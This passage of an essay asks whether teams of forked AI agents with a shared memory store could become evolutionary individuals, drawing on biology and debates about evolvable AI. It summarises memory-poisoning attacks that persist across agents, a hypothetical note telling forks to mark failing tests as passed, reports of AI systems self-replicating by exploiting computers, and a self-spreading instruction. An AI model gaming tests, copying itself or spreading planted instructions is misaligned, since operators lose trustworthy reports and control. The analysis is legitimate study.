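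Conflicting interests also don't always lead to conflict. In colonies whose queen has mated with several males, workers could gain by favouring their full sisters as new queens, but they cannot tell full sisters from half-sisters. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* calls this a potential conflict that never becomes an actual one. Leaving authors' names out of the shared store, as the Minecraft system does with its lessons, might similarly prevent conflict by making it hard for a fork to favour its own copies.

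### Controls for a team of forks

Each of the biological mechanisms has a rough counterpart in software. These matches are inferred from biology, since the mechanisms work on cells, eggs and genes.

| In living things | What it acts on | In a team of forks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell bottleneck | Differences among the members of a new group | Restarting every fork from one snapshot |
| Early germ line | Which changes can reach the next generation | Allowing only some agents to write to the archive |
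| Worker policing | Offspring of members that reproduce anyway | Reviewing entries and rejecting harmful ones |
| Fair meiosis | Unequal chances of being passed on | Rewarding the team and not its individual members |
| Programmed cell death | Damaged or unneeded members | Terminating a fork |

Restarting all the forks from one snapshot removes the variation among them, but they diverge again as they take on different work, and a bad note in the shared memory can survive the restart. Such a bottleneck also helps selection among collectives only if different collectives have different founders. Starting five teams from the same snapshot and the same archive would remove the variation between teams as well as within them.

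Restricting who can write to the archive limits which forks can influence the next team through it, but it also makes the team depend more on those with access. If the curator's own record contains a serious mistake, no other fork can correct the archive. Review spreads that responsibility, but it takes time, and a reviewer with the same weights as the author may miss the same mistakes. Reviewing is also a form of help, since the reviewer does the work and everyone benefits. If the operator copied only the forks that closed the most tasks, careful reviewers would become less common, as would the note-writers.

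Termination differs from programmed cell death in that an operator stops a fork from outside, while a damaged cell usually destroys itself with machinery that every cell inherits. An immune cell killing a cancer cell is perhaps a closer match, although the immune cell belongs to the same body as its target.

### Rewarding the agent or the team

Collective reward directly changes the within-collective term. Suppose the operator gives each agent in the earlier example its collective's average number of copies, which is 2.2 in collective A and 1.3 in collective B. A free-rider no longer does better than a helper in the same collective, so the within-collective term rises from −0.08 to 0, while the between-collective term stays at 0.135. Helpers then make up about 58% of agents in the next round instead of 53%.

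*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* similarly argues that selecting whole groups of people gives their members a shared fate, which favours behaviour that helps the group whether or not anyone understands why. The paper is about human research, so it only indirectly supports selecting groups of agents.

Experiments from 2026 have used both group and individual rewards. Mao and Perrault gave their whole team one reward. If they had rewarded each agent only for the apples it ate, the three that cleaned the river would have earned nothing. Weng and colleagues scored each self-modifying agent separately, and their agents still improved a great deal, so individual scoring doesn't prevent progress. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of reward with everything else held constant, so we can't tell from them how much competition a group reward removes.

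A group reward stops free-riders from gaining an advantage over their teammates but doesn't penalise them, so an idle fork in a good team leaves as many copies as a hard-working one. The agent that hardly moved in Mao and Perrault's game may have had nothing useful to do, but the reward gave it little reason to look for something. An operator could measure each agent's contribution, but using those measurements to choose which agents to copy would bring back the competition that the group reward had removed.

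### When a harmful entry spreads

Shared memory can spread harm as well as useful knowledge. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, examine agents that update their own memories, tools or weights. If an agent starts afresh each time, a malicious instruction usually affects one session, but an instruction saved to lasting memory can influence sessions long after the attack. Drawing on earlier studies, Lin and colleagues also warn that one compromised agent can pass harmful material to others through shared memory.

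In tests of two open-source agent systems, every attack tried on one of them persisted, and its built-in security scanner stopped almost none. The scanner's purpose resembled policing, yet it mostly failed, so a team that reviews the entries in its shared memory may still be poorly protected.

An entry planted by an attacker is more like an infection than a cancer, because it comes from outside. A bad habit that one fork develops and then writes into the store is closer to cancer. In both cases, a live store can spread the same harmful behavior through a whole team within hours. Like a bottleneck, this makes the harm a difference between teams, so the company can drop the affected team and its archive. But that works only if each team has its own store. If all the teams share one, the company might have no unaffected team left to copy.

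### Does suppression by an operator count?

In the twenty-fork example, almost everything that limits competition comes from the operator, who decides which forks can write to the shared memory, which are stopped and whether any leave copies. In honeybee colonies and multicellular bodies, the members themselves limit competition, since honeybees remove one another's eggs and cells inherit the machinery for their own death. It is therefore debatable whether a team kept from competing only by its operator has taken any step towards becoming an individual.

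There is a good case for counting an operator's suppression of competition. Price's equation depends on which agents leave copies, so its within-collective term is zero when their chances are equal, whether a fork or an operator made them so. Gardner's condition for group-level adaptation likewise requires that selection within groups almost end, whatever the cause. Clarke also thought that stable mechanisms in the environment might be enough early in a transition. Conflict is also low without policing in some biological cases. The first clusters of cells were clones because daughter cells stayed together, and bees don't favour their full sisters because they cannot identify them.

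One objection is that selection among collectives cannot improve a rule that is the same for all of them. Suppose a company requires a review of every entry in every team's archive. The rule may reduce conflict, but teams cannot differ in how well they follow it, and no team can pass on a better version. The company designed the rule and can withdraw it at any time. If competition returned as soon as the company withdrew the rule, the teams would have had no way of their own to control competition.

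The two positions answer different questions. An operator who suppresses competition among the agents can create the conditions for selection among collectives, so this suppression should count as a possible start of a transition. It is weak evidence that a transition has finished, because biologists expect the members of a completed individual to be held together by controls that the individual itself builds and inherits.

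How the control passes from one collective to the next matters more than who first wrote it. An operator could write a review rule into one team's archive and leave the forks to apply it, revise it and build the software that enforces it. Later teams would inherit the rule with the archive. If teams had different versions, and those with better versions left more successors, selection could shape the rule much as it shaped policing in bees.

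## Can a whole collective reproduce and be selected?

For selection to shape a review rule in this way, a company would need many teams, and some would have to leave more successors than others. This is probably the hardest condition for agents to meet. A team can run for years, add members and do better work every month without leaving any successors.

Biologists face a similar puzzle with the first groups of cells. Black, Bourrat and Rainey point out in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (2019) that the earliest groups could not reproduce as groups, so selection among groups cannot explain how they gained that ability.

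### Growth and reproduction

If the company doubles its team from twenty forks to forty and all of them use one store, the collective has only grown, as a siphonophore grows by budding another zooid. But if the company copies the store and starts twenty new forks that write only to the copy, it has two collectives. Their stores start identical and then diverge, and the company can keep one team and close the other.

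| What the company does | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds twenty forks to the existing store | Growth |
| Divides the forks into two groups that still use one store | One collective with two work groups |
| Closes the team on Friday and starts another from its archive on Monday | Replacement: one parent and one successor |
| Starts a second team with an empty store | A new collective that inherits nothing from the first team's work |
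| Copies the store and starts a second team that writes only to the copy | Possibly reproduction |
| Does the same but merges the two stores every night | Closer to growth, because the stores cannot diverge for long |

Copying a team's shared memory to start a second team might not count as reproduction, because the second team might ignore what it inherits. It would then resemble the first team no more than it resembled any other team in the company.

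### Bacterial mats with a life cycle

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues gave groups of bacteria a way to reproduce and observed what evolved (*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, 2014). The bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, uses up the oxygen in still broth as it grows. Some mutants make a glue that holds daughter cells together, and these cells form a mat at the surface, where they can get oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so cells in the mat that stop making it multiply faster than the rest. These cheats spread until the mat weakens and collapses.

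A mat cannot produce another mat directly. The cheats, however, are loose cells that can spread, and some of their descendants mutate back into glue-makers. Hammerschmidt and colleagues built a life cycle around this:

1. A single glue-making type founds a mat in a fresh glass tube, and the mat grows for six days.
2. The experimenters check that the mat is intact and collect any loose cells that have arisen in it.
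3. The loose cells grow in a new tube for three days, and some of them mutate back into glue-makers.
4. One colony of the most common glue-making type founds the next mat.

A line of mats died out if a mat collapsed, if it produced no loose cells, or if the loose cells produced no new glue-makers. In a first trial, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats did not produce enough loose cells in time.

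In the main experiment, Hammerschmidt and colleagues divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line died out, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. They replaced about five of every eight lines in each generation. The experiment ran for ten generations, took 140 days and used 2,400 tubes.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues measured a line's fitness by how many new mats it left in competition with a marked strain, and cell fitness by the number of cells in a mat after six days. By the end of the experiment, line fitness had risen and cell fitness had fallen, which is an example of fitness decoupling. The evolved lines produced the cells for the next stage earlier and more reliably, although their loose cells grew no faster than before.

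The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. One mutation raised the overall mutation rate and made a short stretch of DNA likely to gain or lose a letter. Gaining a letter turned glue-making off, and losing it turned glue-making back on. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues reversed the mutation, the line went through its life cycle more slowly and less reliably. The switch arose in only one line but spread to all eight places in that population.

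A control experiment used the same schedule, but the experimenters always passed on a glue-making cell and discarded the cheats. Mats then reproduced much as if a piece had broken off. Line fitness rose here too, but cell fitness also rose and fully explained the improvement. Both experiments had a single-cell bottleneck and selection among lines, so these two conditions were not enough to decouple line fitness from cell fitness.

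The control suggests that if a company copies its best teams and later teams do better, this may simply be because the individual agents have improved. In the main experiment, a line had to succeed in two different ways, because a large mat was useless without loose cells. Teams that pass through an archive have a slightly similar cycle, since an archive does no work and a team that closes many tasks can still leave a poor archive.

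### Keeping lineages apart

*Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when lines mix between generations. In one treatment, each mat's loose cells stayed separate, as before. In the other, the experimenters pooled the loose cells from all the surviving mats in a population and used the mixture to start all eight tubes for the three-day stage. Every new mat still began from one glue-making colony.

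Group fitness rose and cell fitness fell when the lines stayed separate. When the lines mixed, cell fitness rose but group fitness did not change significantly. Mixing made loose cells from different mats compete in the same tube, which favoured fast growth over the traits that help a group complete its life cycle. The new mats also looked alike, so Rose and colleagues infer that little variation remained between lines, although they did not measure that variation.

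A company could make the same mistake by giving each team its own store during the week and merging them all at the weekend. Popular notes would spread to every new team, whether or not they had helped the team that wrote them. Collectives have to stay separate when they reproduce as well as while they work.

### Snowflake yeast

In 2012, Ratcliff and colleagues obtained group reproduction in yeast with a much simpler procedure. According to *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model*, they grew yeast in a nutrient-rich liquid and repeatedly moved only the bottom fraction to fresh liquid, so cells that sank quickly had more descendants. After a few transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters of cells dominated the populations.

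The clusters reproduced by releasing smaller clusters, without first dissolving into single cells, and the new clusters had a minimum size. Black and colleagues add that this form of reproduction used a capacity for programmed cell death that the single-celled ancestors already had. Kalambokidis and Travisano (2023), in *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, found that yeast became multicellular more slowly when it shared its environment with a competing species.

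The yeast experimenters chose which part of the liquid to keep, but the clusters divided without help. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, people moved the cells at every stage. Teams of forks are more like the bacteria, because an operator has to copy the archive and start each new team.

### How surroundings can create selection among groups

Black and colleagues explain how groups could undergo selection before they had evolved a way to reproduce. They imagine bacterial mats attached to reeds in a pond. The reeds keep the mats apart, and when one mat falls off and sinks, cells from another can colonise the empty reed. The reeds are an ecological scaffold, an external arrangement that makes groups compete and leave successors.

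Their mathematical model is simpler than the pond. Food lies in separate patches, and one cell colonises each patch. The cells multiply until the food runs out, and then their numbers decline. At regular intervals, something like wind or a tide carries cells to fresh patches, so the patches with the most living cells at that moment found the most new ones. Some invented numbers show why timing matters:

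| | Dispersal on day 10 | Dispersal on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Living cells in a patch of fast growers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Living cells in a patch of slow growers | 400 | 300 |
| Share of new patches founded by fast growers | 71% | 25% |

Fast growers would always win if both types shared a patch. But they run out of food sooner, so when dispersal is late they start fewer new patches. Slow growers can then take over the whole population, because each patch starts from one cell and the two types rarely compete directly.

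Black and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 200 rounds each, in which mutations could change how fast cells grew. A patch's population initially peaked after 16.5 units of time, and the researchers compared dispersal after 10 and 30 units. In both cases, patches evolved to contain more cells at the time of dispersal. The cells evolved to grow faster with early dispersal and more slowly with late dispersal.

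This gives fitness decoupling a fairly ordinary explanation. Black and colleagues measure a cell's fitness by how fast it multiplies within a patch, and a patch's fitness over the longer time between dispersals. Slow growth is a disadvantage on the first timescale but an advantage on the second. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, who include several of the *Pseudomonas* experimenters, call decoupling a metaphor and discuss its limits.

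Dispersal in the model amounts to pooling all the living cells and drawing some at random, and each drawn cell goes straight to its own patch without first competing in the pool. In Rose and colleagues' experiment, where mixing prevented group fitness from rising, the pooled cells competed for three days. So a company could safely keep all its archives in one place, as long as it did not merge their contents.

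Black and colleagues do not regard the patches as organisms. Without separate patches and dispersal, the groups would immediately lose the properties that allow selection to act on them. But while these conditions last, selection can favour traits that help the group. If dispersal is infrequent enough and a single cell starts each patch, selection can even favour a division of labour in reproduction. Groups may eventually evolve their own ways to maintain the properties that first depended on their surroundings. Black and colleagues see the genetic switch in *Pseudomonas* as a first step towards this.

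### Can an operator be the scaffold?

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that cultural practices, as well as ecological structures, can create heritable differences in fitness at a higher level. A company could create such differences by archiving, copying and discarding teams. The comparison with the bacteria is an inference, since neither Rainey nor the *Pseudomonas* experimenters studied teams of forks.

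| In the *Pseudomonas* experiment | In a company with many teams |
|---|---|
| Separate glass tubes | A separate store for each team |
| A line that cannot complete its life cycle dies out | The company closes a team that fails its weekly checks |
| A copy of a random survivor takes its place | A copy of a working team's archive starts a new team |
| One glue-making type founds each mat | All the forks in a new team start from one agent's record |

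Selection among teams would not require the operator to rank them or intend them to evolve. Hammerschmidt and colleagues chose replacements at random from the survivors, and selection occurred because some lines failed more often than others. A company that replaced each broken team with a copy of any working one would also create selection.

When a company copied its teams would affect what evolved. Forks that write a note about everything might help their team in the first few days, but after a month the clutter could slow everyone down. Copying after two days would therefore favour teams that wrote a great deal, while copying after a month would favour teams that kept their stores tidy. The fast and slow growers in Black and colleagues' model differ in much the same way.

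Teams might also take over some of the operator's role. One store might contain an instruction for the forks to condense their notes every Friday and check that a new agent could understand them. If this made the team's successors less likely to fail, the instruction would spread to more teams, as the genetic switch spread among the bacteria. The operator would still make the copies, but teams would now pass on part of what made the copying reliable.

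### Do new teams resemble their parents?

Selection among teams also requires each new team to resemble its own parent more than it resembles other teams. Biologists measure this resemblance with a parent–offspring regression. In a hypothetical test, a company has five teams with separate memory stores and scores each team out of ten for how reliably its code works. It copies each store to start a new team and scores the new teams a month later. For comparison, it starts five more teams with fresh stores and gives each the same kind of work as one of the parents.

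| Parent's score | New team with the parent's store | New team with a fresh store |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |

If x is the parent's score, y is the new team's score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the slope of the best-fitting line is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Each column averages 6. The parents differ from this average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the squares of these differences add up to 40. The teams with inherited stores differ from it by −3, −1, −1, 1 and 4. The products of each pair of differences add up to 12 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 16 = 32, so the slope is 32/40 = 0.8. For the teams with fresh stores, the products add up to 2, so the slope is 2/40 = 0.05.

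A slope of 0.8 means that if one parent scores a point higher than another, its offspring should score about 0.8 points higher. This lets the company predict the effect of selection. Its two best teams average 9, 3 points above the overall average of 6. If it copied only those two, the next generation should average about 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4. With fresh stores, the prediction is 6.15, so choosing the best parents would barely raise the average.

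The fresh stores are needed because a new team might resemble its parent for other reasons, such as working on the same easy program. Five pairs are very few, so the usual 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.35 to 1.25 for the inherited stores and from −0.35 to 0.45 for the fresh ones.

Even with a slope of 0.8, selection would act on the teams only if their scores affected how often the company copied them.

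### Copying by outside machinery

The forks in the example cannot copy their archive or start another team, but Godfrey-Smith's theory includes reproducers that depend on outside machinery. These are the scaffolded reproducers described earlier, such as viruses. The theory also includes simple reproducers such as bacteria, which use their own machinery, and collective reproducers such as animals, whose parts can also reproduce.

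Despite the similar names, a scaffolded reproducer is different from a group on an ecological scaffold. A virus, which is a scaffolded reproducer, needs a cell to copy it. The cells in Black and colleagues' patches multiply without help, and their surroundings only separate and disperse them. A team of forks would need both kinds of help, because an operator would have to copy it and keep it apart from other teams.

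Viruses evolve even though they rely on cells to copy them, because differences between viruses affect how many copies the cells make. A team's archive could evolve in the same way if its contents affected how often operators copied it. But the team is an odd collective reproducer, because neither it nor its parts can reproduce on their own, so its scores on Godfrey-Smith's scales are only a rough guide.

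### Persistence without reproduction

Some philosophers of biology think that selection can act on things that never reproduce, provided that some last longer than others because of their own properties (differential persistence). This view would fit many agent teams, since a company might maintain a good shared memory for years and never copy it.

If a company began with sixteen teams and closed the worse half every three months, it would have one team left after a year. That team might be excellent, especially if its forks had kept improving the store, but selection between teams could not continue with only one left.

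In the first *Pseudomonas* trial, surviving lines could not replace failed ones, and all 120 soon died out. In the later experiment, about five of every eight lines failed in each generation, but the populations lasted because surviving lines could multiply. Without replacement, 120 lines failing at that rate would fall to about one after five generations (120 × (3/8)⁵ ≈ 0.9).

The company could maintain the number of teams by starting new ones with empty stores. These would not inherit what the surviving teams had learned, so improvements could build up within a team but not spread to others. Persistence may explain why a long-lived store suits its surroundings, but by definition it cannot replace reproduction in a transition in individuality.

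### Is breeding by people enough?

If operators choose which teams to copy, the teams evolve much as dogs and crops have. Researchers disagree about whether such selection is Darwinian in the relevant sense. In an April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

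Müller and colleagues warn that ecosystem scenarios reliably lead to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a sealed digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites. They also think evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition, meaning a change in what evolves and what it is made of. This is broader than a transition in individuality, so it does not require any team of agents to become an individual.

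The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich had already argued for a more reassuring view in *The Selfish Machine*. As Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains, they think evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but people choose which systems to reproduce and often prefer obedient ones, which they call domestication. They agree that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without supervision.

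The two sides draw nearly opposite conclusions from the role of design. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for random mutations. Steels finds the resulting speed alarming, while Boudry and Friederich think deliberate design makes the process less like natural selection.

Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in a July 2026 letter and in a longer version of his argument, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents this system as an AI that improves by rewriting its own code. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that people set the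 coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He seems to be right about this system. Because it selects agents one at a time, it is also not an example of reproduction by collectives.

Müller and colleagues object that nobody centrally controls openly available models, which many users and competitors can copy and modify. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers who produced medieval crop varieties. The users' different preferences might even make AI systems less likely to all evolve in the same selfish direction.

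Müller and colleagues also argue that animal breeders usually selected traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could undermine their control. Boudry counters that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That comparison is not very reassuring for agents, because a chess program doesn't need tools that could copy files or start other programs.

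In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Because the possible harm is so great, they want regulation before the danger is certain. Copying of this kind would count as reproduction by a collective only if the copy included the shared store and a new team formed around it.

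In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding their genes. He also thinks a precautionary approach can neglect the benefits of a new technology, although he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His argument about deception matters most for the evolution of collectives. He argues that a moth's misleading wing pattern affects how many descendants the moth leaves, but a deployed language model's future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

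That argument might not hold for a shared store. Suppose one store contains a note telling forks to mark unreliable tests as passed. The team looks more successful than it is, so the company copies its store and the note spreads. The note's survival then depends on deceiving the operator, even though people control all reproduction. Boudry could reply that engineers would find such notes and select against them, which is plausible when the effects are easy to see. Müller and colleagues' worry about rare failures is stronger when the effects are hard to detect.

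Boudry and his critics mostly disagree about which traits AI will evolve and whether it will escape control. Boudry accepts that controlled breeding meets Lewontin's basic conditions, so an operator's involvement does not prevent teams from being units of selection. A dog is an individual even if a breeder chose its parents. But dogs can breed without people, while the teams in the example would leave no successors if the operator stopped. Requiring complete independence would be too strict, since even viruses don't have it. It seems fairer to ask whether a team's inherited features affect how and how often it gets copied.

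Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a practical way to examine this. They want regulators to ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?", and to check five properties. The twenty-fork example has some of them:

| Property to check | In the twenty-fork example |
|---|---|
| Can the system create copies without human help? | No: the operator starts every team |
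| Do memories, prompts, tools or code persist and pass to successors? | Yes, through the archive |
| Can they change? | Yes: the forks rewrite the store |
| Do rewards, tests or markets favour some versions? | Not among teams, because there is only one team at a time |
| Can the agents reach outside resources? | Partly: they use programming tools |

Rana and Singh designed these checks to assess risk, so the checks do not show whether the agent, the store or the whole team is the unit that reproduces. Their proposal that developers keep lineage records could help, because the records would include memory states and configurations. A company that also recorded each team's performance would have the data for a parent–offspring regression.

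## Is the swarm the right candidate for the new individual?

Lineage records could show that one team descends from another, but someone would still have to decide which unit is reproducing. The obvious choice is the swarm, meaning the team of forks with its shared store, but that could be wrong. The forks may never have been separate enough to join together, or the real individual may be larger and include the people who run the forks.

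The first objection is that a transition joins units that once reproduced separately, but the twenty forks all came from one agent and had no separate past. Starting them looks more like the growth of one body than the joining of twenty individuals.

Taken strictly, this objection would also rule out dogs, because a dog's skin cells have never lived alone and all descend from one fertilised egg. Dogs are still the product of a transition, since their distant single-celled ancestors lived and divided on their own. So the history of separate reproduction has to lie somewhere in the lineage, but the present members needn't have lived apart.

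Forks could have such a history. Suppose a company spends a year copying whichever single agents do best. It then gives the agents shared stores, and they come to rely on their teammates so heavily that only whole teams are worth copying. Agents that once reproduced separately would now reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, even if they all descended from one agent. This doesn't happen in the twenty-fork example, because no fork leaves offspring. The objection is therefore right that starting the team is only growth, but it doesn't show that forks could never make a transition.

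### Parts that come from within

Paul Rainey, one of the *Pseudomonas* experimenters, argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the parts of a new individual don't have to begin as separate lineages. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces something new, which parents later pass on to their offspring. Rainey writes about humans and AI, so applying his idea to swarms of forks is an inference.

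Most of the new things lineages produce don't lead to a transition. When a cell duplicates a gene, the extra copy may take on a new function, but it remains part of the same cell. Language and tools have changed human evolution without creating a new kind of individual.

Transmissible cancers show that a new Darwinian population can come from inside an existing organism. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have escaped the body they arose in and now spread from one animal to another. They accumulate mutations and undergo selection as a population of their own. But the tumour and its host don't form a new individual, because they don't reproduce as a unit and the tumour harms the host.

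Rainey says a transition requires a new "parent–offspring map", a reliable relation between whole parents and whole offspring. The combination of the old lineage and its new component must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. Whether the component came from inside or outside the lineage matters much less. The cheats in the *Pseudomonas* experiments arose inside the mats and could destroy them. Once they helped to found new mats, they became part of how mats reproduced. Rainey still calls that kind of transition fraternal, so a transition can be both autogenic and fraternal.

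For the forks, the component that comes from within is the shared memory store. Its archive already helps form the next team, which meets part of Rainey's condition, but there is still no population of teams for selection to act on.

Entries in a store could also spread like a transmissible cancer. For example, a note might contain an instruction for every agent to copy it into any other store the agent can reach. The note might spread from company to company, change slightly as agents rewrote it, and slow down every team that read it. The copies would then be a Darwinian population, and the teams would only be their hosts.

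### People and AI as one individual

Biologists have considered much larger candidates than a team of software agents. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes some scholars' proposal that human society is becoming a new level of organisation that may dominate the people within it. Rainey (2023) thought this very unlikely. Unlike beehives, societies don't leave offspring societies that resemble them. To change this, a state would have to assign people to groups, forbid them from having children outside those groups and split the successful groups in two. People would have strong reasons to break such rules.

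He considers a partnership between a person and an AI system much easier to achieve, because people already reproduce and pass on their traits. In his example, the law requires everyone to own an AI device. When a child is born, the contents of the parents' devices, including what the software has learned from the parents, go onto a new device for the child. Person-device pairs then produce offspring pairs that resemble them, without any change to human genes. Some families already do something similar when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions.

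Rainey supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An equal mixture looks yellow. The experimenters kept 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every two days they discarded half of them and started two new communities from each of the others, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both strains persisted.

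Selection among communities can therefore hold two partners together even when one would otherwise replace the other, but the experimenters had to keep selecting. Rainey expects, from mathematical models rather than this experiment, that partners will evolve ways of staying together without this help. The timescale would also be much longer for people. At 25 years per generation, 35 generations would take 875 years, and the AI systems would probably change beyond recognition many times in that period.

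Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea further in 2025. According to the Santa Fe Institute, they suggest that humans could become components of an entity that AI coordinates. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes one possible future in which people supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the centre for information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions. These signs show that people and AI affect each other, but not that they reproduce together.

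In 2026, Rainey separated three routes by which people and AI might become one individual:

| Route | What happens to the AI | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | It persists and improves through updates, but has no offspring | No |
| Replicating AI | It forms lineages of its own, which become partners of humans | Possibly, if the partners come to reproduce together |
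| Inherited AI | Parents reliably pass it on to their children | Yes, if children inherit the combination |

Today's large language models mostly fit the first route. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so the models change without reproducing. The models could still affect human evolution by changing which people have the most children. In a borderline case, institutions would allow people to have children only if they were partnered with a particular AI system. Human reproduction would then depend on the partnership, even though the AI had no offspring.

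The second route resembles the origin of the complex cell, because it joins two lineages that can each reproduce. Their interests might conflict, so the partnership would need something like policing or the ability to choose other partners. The third route is the clearest case of an autogenic transition, because humans make the AI and then build it into their own system of inheritance. Rainey thinks the second and third routes could produce the same kind of individual.

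The third route works only if families' AI systems differ and those differences persist. Rainey doubts that the inherited information could ever be free from outside influence, and he worries that governments or religious groups might manipulate it. Less dramatically, ordinary software updates could erase the differences between families if a company regularly replaced what every family's system had learned with one common version. Differences between teams disappear in much the same way when a company merges their stores.

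People have passed on tools for a very long time, but a person and an AI system could become dependent on each other much faster than a person and a hammer. Rainey accepts that a hammer can affect its owner's survival and that its design evolves as people use it. But a hammer barely responds to its owner, whereas an AI system can learn from a person and change that person's behaviour straight away. Even with faster change, the pair would still need to have offspring pairs.

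According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's paper sets out the conditions for such a transition without predicting that it will happen. The operator and the twenty forks are far from meeting them. The operator's children would not inherit the team, and someone else can take over if the operator changes jobs.

### Businesses that copy themselves

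A business combines the operator with the forks more naturally. Businesses vary and compete, but they seldom produce other businesses that resemble them. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. If AI agents held much of the organisation's knowledge, a business could copy the agents and hire new people wherever it still needed them. Businesses that failed to acquire enough resources could not make copies.

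Rainey describes the same possibility. A company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions could become part of an AI system that other people can install elsewhere. Market competition might then favour the businesses that most reliably produced others like themselves. These businesses would probably hire and keep people according to how well they followed the AI system's routines. The idea is still untested, and Schönfeldt calls the results of the theoretical analysis preliminary.

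Fast-food chains have copied detailed routines for decades, but their restaurants don't usually reproduce, because a new restaurant tends to get its routines from head office rather than from one parent restaurant. If a restaurant finds a better way to work, that doesn't by itself create more restaurants like it. Self-copying businesses would form lineages only if each new business inherited the peculiarities of a particular older one.

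A team of forks depends on an outside operator to copy its archive. If the whole business is the individual, that operator becomes one of its parts, along with the forks and their archive. The business could then reproduce by its own efforts, as long as its staff did the copying.

Having created the AI would not guarantee people a leading role. Rainey compares their possible position with that of mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Selection on a combination of humans and AI would favour whatever helped the combination, regardless of which partner had made the other.

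Whether the team or the business is the better candidate depends on what gets copied together. If an archive works equally well for any staff, and companies copy it from one another, the better candidate is the team with its archive. If the archive works only with the staff and habits that developed alongside it, the better candidate is the business. Both could also be individuals, as bees and their colonies are, although being part of a larger individual might leave the swarm less independent.

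### Could all AI minds merge into one?

An even larger candidate, drawn from a speculative argument about advanced AI, is a single "supermind" that contains most other AI minds. Human brains exchange information slowly and nobody can copy them, so every person needs a complete set of mental abilities. AI systems are easy to copy, can communicate quickly and might even exchange parts of their minds, so they could avoid many of the obstacles that keep human organisations from acting as one. A supermind might create specialists whenever it needed them, much as a body produces liver cells and neurons.

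The argument depends on whether greater intelligence always wins. In nature, one species' success often creates opportunities for others. A predator that becomes very good at catching its prey makes that prey scarcer and favours animals that can escape. Partly for this reason, no single species has replaced all the rest. But if a more intelligent mind could do everything a less intelligent one could, and more, it could take all these opportunities itself.

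This might not happen, for several reasons. Extra intelligence might eventually require more resources than it was worth. Some strategies depend on a person's position, so understanding exactly how a president won an election would not make someone president. Independent minds might also explore ideas that one mind would miss, and weaker minds could form a coalition against the strongest. Great distances would protect some independence because signals cannot travel faster than light, but the solar system is probably too small for this to help much. Nobody knows how strong any of these effects would be.

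Even if the argument is correct, a supermind need not be an evolutionary individual. If there were only one, it would have no population to compete in, like the biosphere in Clarke's account. It could control all its parts and last for a very long time without having offspring.

### Three kinds of individual

The supermind shows how easily different ideas of an individual can be confused. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes organisms, which are functional wholes, from Darwinian individuals, which are evolutionary individuals. A third kind of individual is an agent with one set of goals, which may have many parts as long as they all pursue those goals. Something can be an individual in one of these senses without being one in the others.

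| | Reproduces and undergoes selection as a unit? | Works as a whole? | Has one set of goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Mule | No: mules are almost always sterile | Yes | Mostly |
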